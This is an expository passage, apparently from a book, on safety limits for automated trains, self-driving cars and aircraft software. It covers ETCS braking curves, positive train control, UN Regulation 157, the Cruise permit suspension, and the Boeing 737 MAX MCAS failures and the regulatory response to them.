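*a*(safe) = *a*(nominal) × *K*(dry) × [*K*(wet) + *w*(1 − *K*(wet))] + *a*(slope)

*K*(dry) allows for variation between emergency stops on dry rails, and *K*(wet) for the loss of grip on wet ones. The company that runs the track sets *w*, which is 0 if the computer must assume wet rails and 1 if it may ignore them. Suppose the brakes have a nominal rate of 1.3 m/s², the two factors are 0.72 and 0.85, and *w* is 0. Multiplying the rate by both factors gives 0.80 m/s², and a downhill slope of 10 m per kilometre reduces this to 0.70. The train would stop from 160 km/h in 760 m at the nominal rate, and the two factors and the slope together nearly double that distance.

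The agency works through a similar case for a three-coach train at 160 km/h on the same slope. It also allows for errors in the measured speed and for the 3.5 seconds the emergency brake takes to build up. The table shows what happens if the driver does nothing.

| Distance before the stopping point | What the onboard computer does |
|---|---|
| 2,107 m | Tells the driver that the permitted speed is about to fall |
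| 1,707 m | Starts to treat the train as too fast, and then sounds a warning |
| 1,529 m | Applies the emergency brake without the driver |

The driver has nine seconds between the first two points and four seconds between the last two. Some trains also apply the ordinary brake automatically before the final point, because frequent emergency stops can damage wheels and track.

These safety margins take up space on the line. If staff describe the same train's brakes with a single percentage, as they must for trains whose make-up varies, the first warning comes at 2,464 m instead of 2,107 m. The computer has less information about the train, so it has to leave more room.

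### Automatic driving beneath the protection

Metro lines have run trains automatically for decades, and main lines are beginning to add automatic operation on top of ETCS. The driving software chooses when to accelerate and brake to keep the train on schedule and stop it at the right place at the platform. ETCS supervises the software just as it supervises a human driver.

The European Railway Agency gives a target of no more than one dangerous failure per billion hours for the onboard equipment that commands the brakes, which corresponds to safety integrity level 4, the strictest grade. If the driving software tries to run past the end of the train's movement authority, the train will overrun only if this equipment also fails. Even if the software made this mistake every hour, equipment that met the target would allow an overrun no more than about once in 114,000 years of continuous running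 for one train. The driving software therefore does not need to meet level 4 itself for this hazard.

The argument covers only what ETCS supervises. ETCS does not detect a car on a level crossing or a passenger caught in a door, so a train with nobody in the cab needs other protection for these hazards. The target also applies only if the equipment receives correct information. If someone enters a braking percentage that is too high, working equipment will calculate the wrong braking curve, much as a working switch at Buncefield became useless when nobody locked its lever.

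The curve can also stop trains that were in no danger. AŽD's *ETCS Braking curves* reports that the Czech signalling company's automatic-driving team asked its ETCS experts whether ETCS would intervene on a train that was already braking steadily and would stop, for example, 30 m short of its limit. The experts found that it could, because two assumptions in the calculation made the curve too restrictive. Driving software therefore has to brake earlier than is physically necessary, unless someone improves the curve without weakening the protection.

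### Chatsworth and positive train control

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a Union Pacific freight train. The collision killed 25 people, including the commuter train's driver, and injured more than 100. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had missed the signal because he was sending text messages. It named the lack of positive train control as a contributing cause.

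Positive train control uses location data, radio and an onboard computer to stop a train before it moves beyond where it is authorized to go or exceeds a speed limit. It must also protect track workers and stop trains from running through points left in the wrong position. The red signal at Chatsworth was a soft block, in the terms used for software gates, because no equipment on the train enforced it.

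Within five weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law on 16 October 2008. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry regular passenger services or certain highly toxic materials. Railways struggled with radio spectrum, equipment and the need for one company's locomotives to work on another's track. Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and allowed further time until the end of 2020. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was running on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where it was required.

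During the delay, two Amtrak trains derailed on curves where working positive train control would have slowed them. In 2015, one took a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. In 2017, another derailed near DuPont, Washington, killing three.

Liability alone would not have brought the system in. At the time, federal law capped the total that passengers could recover from all defendants in one rail accident at $200 million. Metrolink and the contractor that employed the driver paid that amount, and the judge who divided it among the victims found that it was not enough. Congress raised the cap to $295 million in 2015, with later adjustments for inflation. A liability cap, like a company's limited assets, reduces what a gate is worth to the railway.

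The cap only partly explains the railways' reluctance. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that, over 20 years, positive train control would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The railways could fairly argue that the same money would save more lives at level crossings, where collisions kill more than 200 people a year in the United States and the system does little to prevent them. The estimate left out possible gains in efficiency, but Congress's mandate is hard to defend on the value of prevented accidents alone.

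### UN Regulation 157: approval for a limited envelope

UN Regulation 157 contains the first international rules that let a car drive itself in traffic while the person behind the wheel is free to look away. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national approval authority, which has it tested and audits the manufacturer's safety work.

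The original rules allowed automated driving only up to 60 km/h, which made it mainly useful in traffic jams, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h and permits lane changes. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. To go above 60 km/h, it must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, so that it does not have to stop in fast traffic.

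Some of the performance requirements are as exact as a braking curve. At 60 km/h, a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is greater than:

*v*(rel)/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v*(rel) is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. The requirement also assumes that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is smaller, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable, but the system must still try to reduce the harm.

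The manufacturer must declare a maximum speed based on the sensors' forward range. Railways have a similar method called driving on sight, in which the driver goes slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. Trains use it as a fallback in unusual conditions, while cars travel this way all the time. A car braking at 5 m/s² can stop from 130 km/h in about 130 m, while a train braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 930 m, which is often farther than its driver can see.

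The main weakness of the car's envelope is that the car usually has to check for itself whether it is still inside. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously and to stay off when it cannot meet the requirements. But if dirt on a camera hides both a stationary lorry and heavy rain, the same fault can cause a crash and prevent the car from detecting that it should stop driving. A digital map that confines the car to approved roads is more independent because it does not rely on the camera. Manufacturers can also add a separate monitor that overrides dangerous commands, an approach related to run-time assurance in aircraft.

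### The handover request and the minimal-risk stop

When a car under Regulation 157 nears the limits of the conditions in which it may drive itself, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The reason may be known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, or sudden, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load that has fallen from a lorry. The car must automatically shut off films and other activities on its built-in screens and keep driving while the driver gets ready.

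If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the car to a stop with its hazard lights on. Except in severe failures, the system must give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before starting the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m in that time. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the manoeuvre, takes another 163 m.

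The car must therefore be able to handle more than half a kilometre of road after finding a reason to hand control to the driver. It must not switch itself off when conditions become difficult, because a driver who has been watching a film needs time to understand the traffic and may make the situation worse by grabbing the wheel too quickly.

The driver can override a Regulation 157 system at any moment, whereas ETCS overrides the train driver. The difference is reasonable, because a car driver may see a hazard that the system has missed, while a train driver rarely has better information than the interlocking provides about whether the next block is clear. But it also means the regulation puts no hard limit on a driver who takes control at the wrong time.

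Stopping is also less reliably safe on a road than on a railway. Signalling protects a stationary train by keeping other trains out of its block, but a car that stops in a motorway lane depends on the drivers behind noticing it. Regulation 157 therefore permits an emergency lane change to the hard shoulder. Because changing lanes is also risky, the system may attempt it only if doing so reduces the overall danger.

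### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved wider rules for automated driving that cover vehicles with no driver's controls. The forum also amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations so they could apply to these vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The rules come in two versions under separate treaties. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into domestic law.

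The binding version of the rules cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which cannot be right for the binding version.

Both versions require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must describe the operating envelope, including the roads, weather, lighting and traffic the system is designed for. It must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, record safety data in each vehicle, and report serious events after sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global version contained no numerical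 performance requirements. The draft required, for example, that the system's driving behaviour not cause a collision, but it had no equivalent of Regulation 157's formula for vehicles that cut in.

The standard is a "competent and careful human driver", and the rules give manufacturers considerable freedom to interpret it. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules, describes a proposal under which manufacturers would explain their own interpretation, with no method presumed better than another. This flexibility suits a technology that has to handle situations nobody has listed. It also makes approval less predictable, because two authorities could interpret the same evidence differently.

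Road testing alone can rarely show before approval whether a self-driving system is safer than human drivers. People in the United States die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. A learned model inside a safety trip requires a very large sample for the same reason. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but a system might have fewer minor collisions and still make rare, fatal mistakes. The rules therefore rely heavily on audits and on monitoring after sale.

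The rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that needs such a person must check that they are ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a controlled, safe state if nobody responds. How the fallback should differ between the two kinds of system is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April proposal to delete an explanation of those differences because the drafting group had not fully explored them.

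Countries have also kept their own systems. The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) since before the global rules existed. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California decide who may operate them without a driver. The federal regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs says the consultation will run for a year.

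### Cruise and the withdrawal of permission

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

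On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m (20 feet) at up to 11 km/h. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often the right way to reach a safe state.

The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October, with immediate effect. It said the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to show all of it, but that connection problems probably prevented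 officials from seeing the whole video. It also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging.

The suspension acted as a kill switch for the driverless fleet in California, but it came 22 days after the crash. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations elsewhere too. A railway controller who learned of a dangerous fault could stop the affected trains within minutes, while the department had to gather evidence from the company it was regulating. The effectiveness of a permit as a safety control depends on the information the regulator receives, so a duty to report crashes fully is part of that control.

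The direct penalties were small. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing permission to operate and public trust harmed the company far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

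### Who pays when nobody is driving

A person hurt by a self-driving car may face a difficult argument over whether the owner, the software or another driver caused the crash. Great Britain deals with this by making the insurer pay first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable to the people harmed. They do not have to prove that the software was defective or anyone was careless.

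The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. It can also limit its liability to an owner who altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. A victim who was partly to blame receives less compensation. How much the insurer recovers from the manufacturer may depend on whether software counts as a product, which the Law Commission is now considering.

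The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds the system of permission. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes the user in charge and cannot be prosecuted for offences arising from how the car drives itself. This immunity does not cover matters such as insurance or the vehicle's condition, and it ends if the person fails to take control within the time allowed by a transition demand. The Act also makes it a crime for the entity to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, which addresses the problem that arose with Cruise.

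These provisions depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The handover rule will need particular care, because a short deadline would make people criminally responsible for a car before they were ready to drive it, while a long one would require the car to operate for longer outside the conditions it was designed for.

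American law has no national scheme of this kind, so juries often divide the blame. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone, and while he looked for it, the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

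Autopilot required an attentive driver, so the car was not self-driving under the UN rules. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

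The verdict shows the financial risk of describing a limit in the owner's manual and leaving drivers free to ignore it, although the jury did not rule specifically that software must enforce every operating envelope. Under the British scheme, people harmed by a car that was lawfully driving itself could claim from the insurer first and leave the companies to argue over responsibility. Autopilot would not qualify, so victims of an Autopilot crash would have to rely on ordinary claims against the driver or manufacturer.

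### Why open roads cannot use movement authorities

A movement authority is useful only if the system issuing it can detect that the route is clear and keep it clear. Railways do this by locking the points, detecting trains and barring the public from most of the track. No road authority can guarantee that the next 100 m in front of a car will stay empty, because a child, a cyclist or a driver with no radio link can enter it without permission.

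Capacity is another obstacle. For the three-coach train, the first-warning distance of 2,107 m, an assumed block length of 1 km and the train's own length of 83 m add up to a spacing of almost 3.2 km. At 160 km/h, that is 72 seconds between trains, or about 50 trains an hour. A single lane can carry about 1,900 cars an hour if they are 4.5 m long and keep Regulation 157's minimum distance at 60 km/h.

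This difference comes partly from better brakes and partly from accepting more risk. Railway signalling usually treats the end of the train ahead as a fixed obstacle. A motorist who leaves a two-second gap at 130 km/h is only 72 m behind the next car, although stopping takes about 130 m even when braking at 5 m/s². The gap is adequate only because the car ahead will also need some distance to stop. If that car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the car behind may be unable to avoid it.

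Engineers could apply the railway's method at a single junction by having each car reserve a time and a path through it. A controller would grant the reservation only if no other vehicle had reserved the same space at the same time. Every vehicle would have to take part, and pedestrians would need their own protected time. A traffic light is a rough version of this control, but it cannot physically stop a driver who ignores a red signal.

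Mines, container terminals and other closed sites are better suited to permission for each movement, because the operator can keep the public out, fit every vehicle with a radio and stop all traffic when a person enters. On open roads, a fleet operator can still use a central system to close a district to its own cars or recall them before a storm. This limits where and when the cars may operate, but each car must still determine on its own whether the space ahead is clear.

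## Aircraft: the 737 MAX and limits on what flight software may command

A train can stop and a self-driving car can usually pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If its software has a fault, the pilots or a simpler system must be able to take over while the aircraft can still be recovered. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its counterparts abroad are supposed to ensure this before an airliner enters service. They did not do so for the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

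### What MCAS did

To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided in 2011 to put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher to make them fit. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. US rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the angle increases, but on the MAX the resistance slackened in some manoeuvres.

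Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack and the flaps were up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column, as the rules required. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overcome the elevator, the hinged surface behind it that the pilots move with the column.

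Two reports explain how MCAS came to have so much power. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after obtaining some 600,000 pages of records. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

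### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. It acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, a combination that airline pilots rarely encounter. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. Because a slow aircraft can approach a stall without any extra g-force, MCAS no longer required high g-force to act, and a false angle reading alone could now trigger it.

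Boeing did not update its safety assessment to match. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented failure analysis of any version of MCAS that included the low-speed values, because Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case. The MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and switched to the other on the next.

The 2.5-degree limit also applied only to a single activation. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches. Boeing assumed that the crew would fully undo each movement, which would make repeated activations no more dangerous than one. Two uncorrected activations would move the stabilizer 5 degrees, more than eight times the original maximum. The purchasing agent that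 splits an order to stay under its limit likewise exploits a limit that applies to each action but not to the total.

The pilots also had little time. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. It moved about 1.1 degrees in the four seconds that Boeing assumed pilots would take to react, and reached the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine. In a simulator in 2012, before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

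Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version took readings from two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the column. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, although it had no means of doing so. Participants in a meeting a week later concluded that the problem did not require a redesign.

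Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the larger movement, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement.

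### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They did not know that MCAS existed, but they cut the power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely.

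Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that moves the tail's stabiliser. The software did not change, so only the crew could stop it from acting on a bad sensor reading.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots did cut the power to the stabilizer's motor, but by then the stabilizer was so far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel that moves it manually. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later noted that the force needed to turn the wheel rises with both the aircraft's speed and the stabilizer's displacement. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces, so a crew practising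 there would have found the wheel easier to turn than it was in flight.

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. A false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and corrupted the displayed speed and altitude. The crews therefore had to interpret several alarms at once. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a pilot reaction time but did not specify how to account for simultaneous alarms.

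### The limits the FAA imposed

The aircraft returned to service under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which took effect on 20 November 2020 and required new flight control software.

| | Original software | Software required in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One per flight | Both; if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
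| Repetition | Could act again after every reset | One activation for each high-angle event |
| Size of the command | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no cap on the total | Never so much that the pilots cannot control the nose with the column alone |

The limit on the size of the command gives the broadest protection because it applies regardless of what caused the error. If ice froze both sensors at the same wrong angle, the comparison would find no difference and MCAS would activate, but the pilots could still hold the nose up. The flight control computers now also check themselves and each other, and they stop erroneous stabilizer commands from any source.

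With two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to switch MCAS off. Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and others objected to this design, and several of the roughly 230 submissions to the FAA argued that Boeing should remove MCAS. The agency replied that a system must keep working after a single failure only if the aircraft needs it to fly safely. Tests had shown that the MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS, which operates only at angles outside normal flight, so "off" is an adequate safe state for this function.

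The argument is sound for MCAS, but a false reading still sets off misleading alarms. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pressed for a third source of angle data, so that the software could disregard a faulty sensor that disagreed with the other two sources, and Boeing agreed to develop one. A December 2022 US law requires the third source on the MAX 10, and on older MAX models within three years of the MAX 10's certification.

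The FAA and the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the EU also concluded that every MAX pilot needed training in a full simulator. Boeing had made avoiding simulator training a design goal, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

To get an airliner certified, the manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail and grades each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

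| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to being overwhelmed | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
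| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a failure this rare about once in 333 years. Test flights cannot demonstrate such a rate, because the same fleet would have to fly for about 1,000 years without a failure. Road tests of self-driving cars have the same limitation. Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts, and the result can be trusted only if the grade they began with was right.

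Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A function that relies on that sensor alone just meets the target for a major failure, but the rate is 10,000 times the limit for a failure that can destroy the aircraft. Two independent sensors would both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, although the real rate would be higher because ice or a maintenance error can affect both. US rules also require an airliner to be able to land safely after any single failure, however unlikely.

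The grade, and therefore the amount of redundancy, depended on a guess about how quickly the pilots would react. If they reacted in four seconds and put the stabilizer back, the failure was only a nuisance and one sensor was enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA re-examine every major hazard in which the crew's response is a key safeguard, to see whether any could be catastrophic.

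An outside reviewer might have challenged the assumption, but few were available. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did certification work for the agency. The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the safety documents covering MCAS, then delegated it to this unit.

### Software levels under DO-178C

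Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot give it a failure rate as they would a valve. The industry standard DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for how a company writes, reviews and tests software. Someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but only five objectives at level C.

Level A also requires testers to show that each condition in a rule can change the outcome by itself. If a rule lets the software move the tail only when the angle is high and the flaps are up, this takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. A rule with ten such conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations.

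These methods are good at finding code that does not meet its requirements, but much weaker at catching requirements that are wrong. MCAS read one sensor and acted repeatedly because Boeing had specified it that way. Testing the code to level A would have confirmed that it met this specification but would not have prevented either crash.

DO-178C also fits machine learning poorly. A neural network is a short program that multiplies and adds millions of numbers derived from training data. One test may run every line of the program and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on the next input. The standard also expects engineers to trace code back to written requirements, which they cannot do for a particular number in the network.

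### Run-time assurance

One way around this problem is to stop relying on the complex software. F3269, a standard that ASTM International published for drones in 2017 and later widened to other aircraft, describes run-time assurance. Under this approach, an aircraft can use a function that nobody has been able to certify fully, provided that simpler and better-tested parts surround it.

Suppose a learned program steers a cargo drone through a valley. A monitor checks the drone's height, speed and position against fixed limits. If the drone approaches a limit, a switch transfers control to a backup program that can only climb straight ahead and circle. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the standard for parts whose failure could cause a crash, but the learned program need not, as long as the other three can keep the drone safe whatever it commands.

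The method works only if the switch happens while the backup can still recover the aircraft. If the backup needs 200 m to climb clear of a hillside, a monitor that switches when the drone is 20 m away is useless. The limit has to allow for the worst command the learned program could give, the delay in detecting it, the time the switch takes and the space the backup needs. A train's onboard computer makes the same kind of calculation when it works out a braking curve.

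Like the trip on a petrol tank, the monitor needs its own sensors. It also covers only the hazards its designers thought of, so a height limit does not stop the drone from hitting a crane missing from the map.

A false alarm can also be dangerous. MCAS was meant to improve safety, but it took control of healthy aircraft because of a false reading. Run-time assurance carries the same risk if the backup makes a violent manoeuvre when nothing is wrong. Designers have to show either that an unnecessary switch to the backup is harmless or that it is as rare as any other failure with the same effect.

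### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, first fitted to the F-16, guards against pilot error. Flying a working aircraft into the ground had been the main cause of death among F-16 pilots. Some were disoriented or distracted, and others had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape at that moment, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come within a small buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It then returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any point.

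For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle θ, the height lost during a pull-up at *n* times the force of gravity is roughly:

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos θ)/[*g*(*n* − 1)]

An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 470 m in a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at 177 m/s, so if it needs a second to roll upright first, it must start the recovery at about 640 m. If it starts half a second late, it will be almost 90 m short of the height it needs.

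A system that intervened five seconds sooner, at about 1,530 m, would interrupt ordinary training and could spoil an attack, because fighter pilots dive steeply and fly low on purpose. Pilots who found it a nuisance would switch it off and lose its protection. The designers therefore ranked their aims in strict order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and only then avoid the collision.

The system intervenes only in the last second or two in which an escape is possible. A pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up by then, so the delay makes it much more certain that intervention is needed. But it also leaves little margin for errors in the map or the measured speed. The system also cannot save an aircraft that is flying too slowly to pull up.

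The Air Force credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. In 2016, a student over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive while he was still regaining consciousness. The total depends on the Air Force's judgement that each pilot would otherwise have crashed, which seems safe for an unconscious student but less certain for a pilot who was already starting to react.

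Late intervention suits a fighter better than an airliner. An airliner cannot pull 5 g, so it needs much more height to recover, and its passengers may not be strapped in. Airline pilots also have no reason to dive at the ground, so an earlier limit would rarely get in their way.

### Rules for machine learning

Regulators have moved slowly on learned functions. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets no requirements. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and learning from them, and it distinguishes systems that finish training before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. For now, companies seeking approval for a learned function must negotiate it with the FAA case by case.

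EASA has gone further, publishing its first formal regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and taking comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on several years of guidance on what EASA calls learning assurance, which supplements DO-178C with steps that conventional software does not need. A company must define the conditions in which the model will work, show that the training data covers them, keep separate data for testing, and provide evidence that the model performs acceptably on inputs not used in training. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves fully autonomous ones for later.

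SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the American and European industries, have a joint committee working on a common process for developing learned functions. The planned publication date of the standard, ARP6983/ED-324, has been pushed back more than once. Even after publication, manufacturers can rely on it only once the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to meet their rules.

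### What Boeing paid

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA's pilot-training evaluators. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for the airlines that had bought the MAX and $500 million for the families of the dead. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

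US prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the deal. Under a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing avoided a conviction and committed about $1.1 billion more, made up of $243.6 million in fines, $444.5 million for the crash victims' families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. He said he did not think the agreement served the public interest, but held that he had no power to refuse.

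The families could also sue. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate the family of a passenger killed on an international flight without proof of fault, up to a limit of roughly $155,000 in 2019. Larger sums had to come mainly from Boeing, which in 2021 signed an agreement accepting responsibility for the Ethiopian crash. Families who signed it gave up punitive damages in exchange for having to prove only the size of their loss. Boeing settled most of the claims privately. The first verdict came in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. The 2021 fund for families had come to about $1.4 million for each person killed.

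Securities regulators fined Boeing $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million for misleading investors, and neither admitted wrongdoing. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, was the only person to face criminal charges, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The grounding cost Boeing far more than the court cases did. In January 2020 the company put the total at over $18 billion, including compensation to airlines and higher production costs. Every aircraft already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, which could have exposed the false reading on both flights.

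## Medicine: insulin pumps that set doses and software that renews prescriptions

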